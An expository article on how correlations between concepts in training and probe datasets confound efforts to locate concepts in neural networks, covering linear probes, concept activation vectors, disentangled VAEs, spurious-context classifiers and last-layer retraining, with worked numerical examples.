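# Co-occurring concepts in data as a confound when locating concepts inside neural networks

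## Finding a concept inside a model, and the two datasets involved

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation, which the next layer uses to compute its own. Interpretability research tries to establish what these numbers represent. Much of it looks for concepts, which are properties that a person can name and label in an example, such as "dog", "striped" or "true statement". To find a concept, researchers collect examples with and without it, run them through the network, and look for a consistent difference between the two groups' activations.

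That difference can have more than one source when concepts co-occur, meaning they appear together more or less often than they would if they were independent. Suppose most photographs of dogs in a collection also show a leash. The difference between the "dog" activations and the rest may then come from the dogs, the leashes or both, and the researcher will label it "dog" in every case. The leash is a confound, a second variable that is correlated with the concept and can produce the same measurement.

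### Activations, directions and probes

An activation of, say, 2,048 numbers is a vector in a 2,048-dimensional space. Most methods for locating concepts assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that activations lie further along it when the input has the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the assumption's name. The assumption does not hold for every concept, since some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a concept's direction has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, layer, definition of the concept and evaluation dataset. The choice of definition can greatly affect the results. In one network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones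 from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%.

Those linear classifiers are called probes. To build one, a researcher records the model's activation **a** at one layer for each labelled example, then fits a vector of weights **w** and a number b so that **w**·**a** + b is positive for examples with the concept and negative for the others. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.) The vector **w** is called the concept activation vector, or CAV. Some researchers skip the classifier and subtract the mean activation of the examples without the concept from the mean activation of those with it.

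Cosine similarity compares two such vectors by angle alone. It is their dot product, **u**·**v**, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a cosine well above zero between the vectors for "dog" and "leash" is unlikely to arise by chance. A direction that responds to both concepts is called entangled.

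Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy or its AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every positive example below every negative one gives 0. Researchers can also test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation, running the remaining layers, and observing how the output changes. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes a well-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. Raising the feature's activation shifted the model's text towards the topic of the bridge.

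### Decodable and used

A high probe score shows that a concept is decodable, meaning that a simple rule can recover its label from the activations. However, the model's later layers may not use that information.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from the models' sentence vectors with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from word vectors learned in earlier training. When the word vectors started out random instead, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still above chance.

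Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then deleted features and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe, but to which the model's answer was less sensitive, flipped 6% of answers. Deleting equally large sets of features that mattered to both flipped up to 27%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. So even a good probe can put much of its weight on information that has little effect on the output.

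### Two datasets, two ways to go wrong

Every search for a concept inside a model involves two datasets. The training data are the examples from which the model learned. The probe dataset is the set of labelled examples that the researcher later uses to study the trained model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) expressed a probe's performance as a function of both datasets, the model and the probe, and noted that few people had by then studied the effect of either dataset. Training data may run to billions of words, whereas a probe dataset can be very small. For example, in *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained their probes on 50 images with the concept and 50 without.

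A correlation in the training data can change the model. If dogs and leashes nearly always appear together, the model may gain little from representing them separately, or may learn to treat a leash as evidence of a dog. A correlation in the probe dataset affects the fitted vector **w** but not the model. The fitting procedure favors any direction that separates the two sets of examples, and the leash direction does this well even if the model represents dogs and leashes completely separately.

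### A thousand photographs

Suppose a probe dataset has 1,000 images, of which half contain a dog and half contain a leash. If the two were independent, each of the four combinations of dog and leash would have 250 images. In this dataset they are far from independent, and the last column shows what happens if the "dog" probe actually detects only leashes.

| Image shows | Number | Correct answer | Leash detector's answer |
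|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with leash | 450 | dog | dog |
| Dog alone | 50 | dog | no dog (wrong) |
| Leash alone | 50 | no dog | dog (wrong) |
| Neither | 450 | no dog | no dog |

The phi coefficient measures correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Its numerator is the product of the two matching counts (both present, both absent) minus the product of the two mismatched counts (only one present). Its denominator is the square root of the product of the four totals, which here are 500 with dogs, 500 without dogs, 500 with leashes and 500 without leashes. This gives (450 × 450 − 50 × 50) / 250,000 = 0.8.

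The leash detector has 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9. Neither figure would look suspicious, because *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifiers behind CAVs typically reach 80–95%. Testing on held-out images doesn't expose the problem either, because a random sample has the same proportions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that poor accuracy makes it easy to notice when a layer has no linear trace of a concept, whereas a probe that has learned a correlate can go unnoticed because its accuracy is high.

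The detector is wrong on all 100 mismatched examples, the dogs without leashes and the leashes without dogs. On the other 900 images it is indistinguishable from a perfect dog detector, so only the mismatched tenth of the data provides evidence about what the probe detects. A probe dataset of 100 images with the same proportions would have about ten mismatched examples, too few for a firm conclusion, which is a good reason to collect them on purpose.

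Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, ran this comparison on two language models, with correlations of the same strength as in the table. One probe target was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, and the confound was their opinion of the food. On one of the models, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.966, but probes within 0.01 of that score had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.69 on reviews where the two opinions disagreed. When the target was toxicity, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group, which is worse than guessing.

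A probe can rank the mismatched examples perfectly even if its score partly reflects the confound. For example, if a probe's score is 1 for a dog plus 0.6 for a leash, images with both score 1.6, images with only a dog score 1, images with only a leash score 0.6, and images with neither score 0. Every image with a dog outranks every image without one, so the AUROC is 1, even on the mismatched images alone. The leash's effect is visible when comparing images that all have a dog, or all lack one, because adding a leash raises the score by 0.6. Real activations are noisy, and the two mismatched groups will overlap first because their scores are only 0.4 apart. Klein also notes that a detector of the confound's absence would rank the mismatched examples perfectly. It would fail on the other examples, so one needs the results for all four groups.

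### The four combinations

Either dataset can be balanced, with leashes in half of the dog images and half of the other images, or correlated, with leashes more common in the dog images. The expected observations differ in each case.

| Training data | Probe dataset | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | The dog probe works equally well with and without leashes. |
| Balanced | Correlated | The probe fails on mismatched images, though the model itself still recognises the dogs. A new probe, fitted on balanced images, works. |
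| Correlated | Balanced | If the model kept the concepts apart, the probe works. If it merged them, the probe still responds to leashes, and the model's own answers may go wrong on mismatched images. |
| Correlated | Correlated | The probe scores high and the "dog" and "leash" vectors look alike. Nothing in these results identifies the dataset responsible. |

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, varied the training and probe datasets separately. They pasted an artificial microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions and controlled how often it appeared in the melanoma class. One model was trained without the lens. They examined this model with probe datasets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the lens rose too, up to 12% of the total over 18 labels, even though the model had not changed. The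 model did represent melanoma, and the most likely explanation is that the probe could predict the lens increasingly well by detecting melanoma.

For the opposite test, they trained ten models with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma images and examined all ten on the same photographs, so any difference had to come from training. By their measure, which divides a layer's variance among all the labelled concepts, the lens's share at the output rose from about zero to 43%. The earlier layers showed that a concept can be decodable without being used. Early layers encoded the lens in both the clean model and one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, but it remained at the prediction only in the second.

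Klein found that in language models, the mixing of concepts came mainly from the probe dataset. People write "I" or "my" about equally often in good and bad product reviews. But when Klein selected reviews so that first-person wording went with negative opinions 90% of the time, adding or removing such wording typically moved the "negative opinion" score by 12–17% of the distance between the two classes. With balanced reviews, the effect mostly disappeared. More of it remained in the restaurant reviews, where the directions for food and service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, and some of the mixing there does seem to come from the model.

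### Tests with a known answer

With natural photographs, nobody knows for certain which concepts a model uses, so a surprising result may come from a flawed method or from an unusual model. A synthetic test removes much of that doubt because the experimenter generates the data, decides how often two concepts occur together, and writes the rule that determines the label. If the rule depends on only one of the concepts, a model that labels every example correctly, including those where just one concept is present, cannot be relying on the other concept alone.

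Ravichander and colleagues used pairs of letter strings, with a label that depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c in one of four ways: at random, in correlation with a feature unrelated to the label, as a partial clue to the label, or as a complete clue. Probes detected c well above chance in all four cases, including when it was inserted at random.

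Nicolson and colleagues built images from coloured, textured shapes and made three versions of the dataset. Red and triangle were independent in the first, only triangles could be red in the second, and the two always appeared together in the third. Across the three versions, the cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors rose from no positive association to nearly the similarity of a concept with itself. In the second version, the class "striped triangle" did not depend on colour, and the model correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set, so it probably did not need red to recognise them. An importance score for red was still high.

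Klein generated artificial activations without using a model, by adding a target direction, a confound direction and noise. Raising the correlation in the data made the probes sensitive to the confound even when the two directions were at right angles. Tilting the directions towards each other did the same even when the data were balanced. This confirms that either cause is enough on its own, though Klein does not claim that the setup represents real activations. Synthetic tests show that a method can fail, and how, but not how often it fails on ordinary photographs or text.

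### When a correlation belongs to the concept

A dog without a leash is still a dog, but other pairs of concepts are harder to separate. For example, Nicolson and colleagues regard the sky and blue as inherently linked and would not treat them as independent. They also found that their "red" vector pointed partly away from blue and green. It would be odd to call this a confound, since each shape in their images had a single colour, so "red" implied "not blue".

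Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, go further and count it as a defect if a model's concept vectors don't reflect known correlations. For example, birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and in their view a good representation should capture that. Their other example, that patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices, is more contentious because many researchers would see a hazard in a model capturing that correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss a pneumonia detector that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient before an X-ray.

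*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) proposes a distinction between core features, which are always part of the object's definition, and spurious ones, which only tend to appear with the object, as fingers do with a band-aid. In practice, five crowd workers voted on each of 1,160 features from an image classifier, and the majority called 160 of them spurious. The word "always" is stricter than it looks, because many photographs of dogs show no legs, yet few people would call legs spurious.

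*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of correlation, uses harm as the criterion instead. People use context too, but a correlated feature becomes harmful when it can trigger the prediction with no object present. Bell and Wang found four standards in the machine-learning literature: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether it does social or ethical harm. Very few of the papers they read relied on a formal causal definition. The standards give different results for the leash, which has no bearing on what a dog is and would mislead a model in a town full of strays, but which a person might well use to recognize a dog in a blurred photograph. Someone who wants to name a direction "dog" has to choose a standard before fitting anything, because the choice determines which images count as mismatched.

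## What correlated training data do to the model's own representation

Balancing the probe dataset removes the correlation between dogs and leashes from the probe's data, but this is of little use if the model itself has merged the two concepts. The model may keep enough information to tell them apart but spread both over the same activation values, so that no single value represents either. A linear probe can handle this mixing because it can choose any direction in the activation space. Alternatively, the model may lose the information that distinguishes the concepts, in which case no probe can recover it.

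Two research communities have studied how correlated training data affect a model's representation, mostly separately, and their results seem to conflict. Researchers studying models that learn without labels find that correlated concepts become mixed, while those studying image classifiers find that a model usually still represents an object's own features, even when it relies heavily on the background.

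### Why an independent prior forces mixing

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and a decoder network, which turns the list back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes the latent variables towards a fixed distribution, the prior, in which they are independent. Running the decoder on latent variables drawn from the prior generates a new image. Researchers hope that each latent variable will come to control one property of the image, or "factor", such as colour or size. They call such a representation disentangled.

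Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that correlations in the data undermine this hope. Suppose, as in their example, that one latent variable controlled only foot length and another only height. Because the prior makes the two variables independent, the decoder would produce tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data, and training penalises that mismatch.

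Other latent variables fit an independence prior better than foot length and height do. If foot length F and height H are both measured in standard deviations, then F + H and F − H are uncorrelated however strongly F and H are correlated, because their covariance is Var(F) − Var(H) = 0. If F and H are jointly Gaussian, the sum and difference are also independent. So a model with one variable for overall size and another for "large feet for one's height" can satisfy the prior and still match the data, but each variable depends on both foot length and height.

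Proposition 1 of the paper generalizes this point. Let **c** be the true factors and **z** the latent variables. Suppose the latent variables are independent under the prior, the true factors are dependent, and some smooth, invertible map turns the distribution of **c** into the prior. Then the model can match the data distribution exactly only if **z** is entangled, meaning that the latent variables do not correspond one-to-one to the factors. If each latent variable were an invertible function of a single factor, the latent variables would also be dependent, contradicting the prior, because transforming dependent variables separately with invertible functions cannot make them independent.

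The proposition applies only to a perfect fit under an independent prior, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have. It shows that the latent variables mix the two factors, but because the map is invertible, both factors can still be recovered from the latent variables taken together.

### The experiment with 4,260 models

Real VAEs do not fit their data perfectly, and several variants add penalties intended to favour disentanglement. Träuble and colleagues therefore tested six variants on three artificial image collections in which every factor is known: dSprites (flat shapes), Shapes3D (solid objects in a room) and MPI3D (a robot arm). In each collection they correlated one pair of factors by drawing their values with probability proportional to

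exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. The values fall in a band around a diagonal line, and σ is the width of the band, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They used widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 of a factor's range, and no correlation at all. For continuous factors these three widths give correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

Each condition had 180 models, one for each combination of six methods, six settings and five random starts. The study trained 2,880 models without supervision and another 1,380 on paired images. The table gives a score for how hard it is to separate the correlated factors by their latent variables, where higher scores mean more mixing. The median for the other pairs of factors is in parentheses.

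| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

Mixing grows with correlation in all three datasets, but the effect is large only on Shapes3D. On the other two, the correlated pair is just 0.04 above the median even at the strongest correlation. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal the problem.

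In the best Shapes3D model at σ = 0.2, the mixing followed the sum-and-difference pattern. Changing one latent variable moved size and viewing angle together along the main line of the correlation, and changing another moved them less, at right angles to that line.

The same model could still tell size and angle apart. The latent variables for the training images formed a slanted grid, and those for combinations of size and angle absent from training fell where the grid would have continued. The decoder also reconstructed these new combinations correctly.

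If the representation still contains the information about both factors, a few labels should be enough to separate them. Using 100 labelled images, the researchers identified the two mixed latent variables, fitted a linear regression from them to the true factors, and replaced the variables with its predictions. At σ = 0.2, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels only brought it down to 0.15, so some mixing remained. At σ = 0.4, it fell from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the other pairs. The linear correction fails in some cases, for instance when more than two latent variables are mixed or when a factor, such as colour, has no natural order. A nonlinear function can do better in those cases.

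Training on paired images worked even better. The images in each pair differed in a single factor, and no label identified that factor. Models trained this way often achieved a perfect disentanglement score at every strength of correlation. When object size changed, the new size came from those common at that viewing angle, so the pairs did not add unusual combinations. The improvement came from changing one factor, even slightly, while everything else stayed the same.

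### Independence is the wrong target

One response to mixing is to enforce independence more strongly. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) divides a representation into one part per concept and shows that forcing these parts to be independent makes matters worse, even when every training image has labels for all the concepts. If dogs and leashes are correlated in the world, an accurate dog part and an accurate leash part must be correlated too. If the parts are forced to be independent, at least one must lack some information about its own concept.

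They propose conditional independence instead. Among images that all contain a dog, the dog part should carry no information about the leash part, and the same should hold among images without dogs, among images with leashes, and among images without leashes. The two parts can then be correlated across the whole dataset, but only as much as the concepts themselves are.

A small linear example shows the difference. A model estimates two signals, which have a correlation of 0.8, from a noisy observation of each. It is tested on data with the same correlation and on data where the signals are uncorrelated.

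| Training objective | Weight on the signal's own measurement | Weight on the other measurement | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accuracy and independence | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy and conditional independence | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The weight of 0.14 in the first row corresponds to the leash in the dog detector. It improves accuracy because the measurements are noisy and the other signal provides useful evidence as long as the correlation holds. Conditional independence lowers accuracy on the original data by one percentage point, but the resulting estimate does not depend on the correlation.

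Funke and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, selected so that being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. An ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the rare unsmiling men. Training for conditional independence reduced this to 25%, which is still high. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore.

### Later methods without the independence assumption

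Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, relax the assumption that factors are independent. They require every combination of factor values to be possible, but not as frequent as independence would imply, so cows on sand can be rare as long as they can occur. For each pair of latent variables, their method lists all combinations of the values seen in a batch of images and finds the combination furthest from any real image's values. Training then reduces that distance.

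The main measure, DCI disentanglement, is 100 when each latent variable is informative about only one factor. On Shapes3D, a standard VAE variant scored 70.7 without correlations and 37.1 with three correlated pairs. Adding the new penalty raised these scores to 91.2 and 47.9, but the score was still much lower with correlations. With only one correlated pair, the standard model scored 71.6, no worse than with none, which supports the warning that overall scores can hide a single mixed pair.

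Correlations affected a more recent method much less. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) swap random latent variables between two images and decode the result. They train the encoder so that the composite image looks realistic and encoding it again recovers the latent variables used to make it. On Shapes3D, their DCI score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.837 without correlations and 0.801 with three correlated pairs. The drop is smaller than the variation between random starts. The three pairs include all six factors in Shapes3D, so there were no uncorrelated factors to mask a larger drop in the overall score.

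In the paper's description of these tests as having "0.1 correlation", 0.1 is the width σ, as in the work of Roth and colleagues. A band that narrow gives each pair a correlation of about 0.94, so the result is more impressive than the description suggests, although it comes from three random starts on one artificial dataset. It also fits Proposition 1. The method doesn't require latent variables to be independent, so nothing in the method favors mixing correlated factors.

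### Classifiers that rely on context

A classifier only has to predict a label, and context often makes that easier. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) give an example from COCO-Stuff, a large collection of labelled photographs in which skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. To find the most affected categories, they divided a trained classifier's average predicted probability for an object when another category was present by its average when that category was absent. They then examined the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

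For these pairs, the classifier's mean average precision was 66.2 when the object appeared in its usual context and 24.5 when it did not. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with the object above those without it, with 100 being perfect.) Reliance on context probably explains only part of the gap. Objects photographed alone also appear from more varied viewpoints, and average precision tends to be lower when there are fewer images to find. The researchers also chose these pairs because they were the worst in the dataset.

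They then reserved half of the classifier's final features for learning objects away from their usual context. Precision on objects without their companions rose to 28.8, and the gain was much larger for skis, at 24.2 points. Precision on objects with their companions hardly changed, at 66.0. Heat maps suggested that the reserved half responded to the object, such as a car, and the other half to its surroundings, such as the road.

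A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), confirmed the gap in precision more clearly than the benefit of splitting the features. In a test on animal attributes, a standard classifier's precision for "tree" was 93.8 when the animal also had the attribute "tail" and 42.7 when it did not. Splitting the features lowered the second figure to 41.1, whereas the original work had reported a rise from 36.5 to 55.0.

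*Noise or Signal* (2020) showed that image classifiers can often identify an object's class from the background alone. It also introduced the background gap, the difference in a classifier's accuracy between two sets of edited images. To make the first set, researchers cut out objects and paste them onto backgrounds from other images of the same class. For the second, they use backgrounds from random classes. Both sets involve cutting and pasting, so visible edges can't explain the difference.

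The most widely used test of this kind is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The model must classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds from photographs in which the birds have been pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 (5%) have a mismatched background, and the correlation between bird type and background (phi coefficient) is 0.87. Researchers usually measure success by worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird type and background.

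### Whether the object's own features survive

These results show that classifiers use context, but not whether they also learn the object's own features. A model could misclassify a waterbird in a forest because it never learned the features of waterbirds, or because it learned them but gives more weight to the trees.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compared these explanations. They trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds had a matching background. Then they tested each classifier on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background.

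| Training birds with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The right-hand column barely changes. Even the model that never saw a mismatched bird, and did worse than a coin toss on its hardest combination, could identify the birds once the background was removed. Its scores for a whole image were also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, like a detector that gives 1 point for a dog and 0.6 for a leash. The background strongly influenced the answer, but it had not become part of how the model recognised a bird.

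However, all these models had learned from ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, before training on Waterbirds. They may have learned their bird features from ImageNet, in which case the last row is weak evidence of what a model can learn from perfectly correlated data.

A second experiment avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to classify. The bottom half was harder to classify and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The label always matched the bottom half, and matched the top half in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

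When the top half of the image matched the label in 100% of the training data, the networks relied entirely on that half and got every image wrong in the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the features just before the output, using images in which the four combinations of top and bottom halves were equally common. The classifier identified the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the match was 99% or 95%, the classifier identified all three types of image nearly as well as it did for a network trained on the bottom half alone.

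One mismatched image in a hundred made a large difference in the hardest case. A likely reason is that a network using only the top half would get that image wrong, so it could still reduce its training error by learning to distinguish cars from trucks. With perfect correlation, learning that distinction would not reduce the error any further. Some of the harder features may still develop by accident, which is easier to imagine for a 7 and a 9 because their strokes are much like those of a 0 and a 1.

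The researchers had good reason to fit a new classifier instead of blacking out the top half. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat a black area as evidence of a 1. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) takes a similar precaution with photographs, placing cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds to isolate the part of recognition that comes from the object.

### Retraining only the last layer

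If a network has learned good features and only weights them badly, then changing the weights should be enough to fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the last layer of each trained network and leaving the rest unchanged. They fitted the new layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. They tried the method on two image tasks and two text tasks. In the celebrity photographs, the task was to identify blond hair, and blond men made up only 1% of the data. In MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and words such as "never" were correlated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task was to identify toxic comments, and the groups depended on whether a comment mentioned a particular identity, such as a religion.

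The last column of the table is for group DRO, a method that trains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups on which the network does badly.

| Task | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

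Training a new last layer worked about as well as retraining the whole network, though average accuracy was 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than with ordinary training. This is good evidence that the correlation had mainly affected the weights in the last layer.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data is the same operation as fitting a linear probe on a balanced probe dataset, so it is also relevant to the search for concepts. Where it succeeds, the model contains a direction that identifies the object without depending much on the context. The early layers of Rane and colleagues' melanoma classifiers encoded an artificial lens whether or not the prediction depended on it, which also suggests that a correlation can change what a model uses more than what it represents.

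Last-layer re-training does not always make a classifier robust to spurious correlations. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

The original paper shows some of the limits. Image classifiers tend to recognize objects by texture, whereas people use shape. When the two conflicted, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%, so most of the difference in this case depended on the learned features. The paper also cites earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen, in which networks trained on artificial data failed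 to represent some of the features that predicted the label.

### Co-occurrence in pretraining data

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the correlation. The large collections of captioned images used to train current vision-language models naturally contain far too many correlations for anyone to balance. CLIP, one of the best-known of these models, learns to match images with their captions and can then classify a new image by comparing it with several candidate descriptions.

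*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examined CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset. For each pair of words it calculated their pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of

P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word)).

The result is zero if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. In the thousand photographs of the previous section, dogs and leashes would have a ratio of 0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.8, and so a positive value. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each word, it distinguishes words that rarely occur together from words that are simply rare.

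The researchers then generated images of many pairs of concepts and measured how well CLIP classified them. Accuracy rose with the pair's mutual information in the captions, with a correlation of 0.97, and differed by 14 percentage points between the top and bottom 5% of pairs. The model therefore has more trouble recognising familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations, although a gap of this size is far from a complete failure.

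Larger models that use CLIP to process images showed the same tendency. The correlation was 0.70 on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, and 0.62 on VQAv2, a more general set. The weakness may lie in the image representation these models take from CLIP, or they may have learned similar associations from their own training data. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether CLIP had mixed the concepts, lost one of them, or kept both and weighted them badly. Finding out would require a probe fitted on balanced combinations, as in the experiments on the last layer.

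### Why the two lines of research disagree

Much of this difference comes from the training objectives. A VAE with an independent prior fits its data less well if it gives correlated factors separate latent variables. A classifier has no similar penalty for representing the bird and the background separately, and it can add up the evidence from both, as the Waterbirds models did.

Labels also affect whether a model separates correlated concepts. On a mismatched image, the label fits the object but not the context, which encourages a classifier to learn the object's own features. A VAE trained without labels has no signal that object size and viewing angle are separate. Paired images provide some signal, and they were enough to undo most of the mixing.

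The two kinds of study also differ in how many mismatched examples the training data contain. In the VAE experiment at σ = 0.2, the most extreme mismatch was about four millionths as likely as a perfect match, so in practice it never occurred. Waterbirds has 240 mismatched images. Even a few mismatched examples can matter a lot, since the network trained on cars and trucks had adequate features at 99% correlation but not at 100%.

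Studies of VAEs measure whether each latent variable stands for one factor, whereas studies of classifiers measure whether any weighted sum of features can recover the object. A representation can fail the first test and pass the second. The Shapes3D models came close to this, since their latent variables were mixed but a linear regression with 100 labels removed much of the mixing. Researchers who interpret a model by naming its individual variables, as they do with sparse autoencoders, may therefore find a blend of two concepts even when a balanced probe could recover each one.

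## How a fitted probe takes in a co-occurring concept

When two concepts are correlated in a probe's training data, the probe can learn a mix of both, even if the model represents them separately.

### The difference of means

Suppose a layer represents dogs along a direction **u** and leashes along a direction **v**, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for an image is

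**a** = D**u** + L**v** + noise,

where D is 1 if the image shows a dog and 0 if not, and L is the same for a leash. This model does not confuse the concepts, since adding a leash to an image does not move its activation along **u**.

In the thousand photographs from the first section, the 500 dog images have a mean activation of **u** + 0.9**v**, because 450 of them also show a leash. The other 500 images have a mean of 0.1**v**. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives a "dog" vector of **u** + 0.8**v**, and the same calculation for leashes gives **v** + 0.8**u**. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 1.6/1.64, or about 0.98, although the model's own directions, **u** and **v**, have a cosine of 0.

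The 0.8 is the share of dog images with a leash minus the share of other images with a leash, so collecting more photographs in the same proportions doesn't change it. In a balanced dataset, both means contain 0.5**v**, which cancels when they are subtracted, leaving **u**. If the two labels agree on every image, both vectors are **u** + **v**, and nothing in the data indicates which concept the researcher meant.

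The leash component matters much more when the vector is used for steering than when it is used to rank images. Without noise, **u** + 0.8**v** still ranks every dog image above every other image, but steering with it adds 0.8 units of leash for every unit of dog.

### Least squares and the effect of noise

A probe fitted by least squares minimises the average squared difference between its score and the label. Its weights are **w** = Σ⁻¹**c**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and **c** lists the covariance of each axis with the label. For the dog label, **c** is (0.25, 0.20). Without noise, the variance along each axis is 0.25 and the covariance between them is 0.20, which gives weights of 1 for **u** and 0 for **v**. The leash axis gets no weight, despite its correlation with the label, because the dog axis alone predicts the label perfectly.

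Noise changes this. The table shows the weights for three levels of noise and the resulting AUROC if the noise is Gaussian and independent on the two axes. The last column gives the AUROC of a pure dog detector, which uses only **u**.

| Noise variance (dog axis, leash axis) | Weight on dog | Weight on leash | AUROC, all images | AUROC, mismatched images | AUROC of **u** alone, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
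| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 1, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

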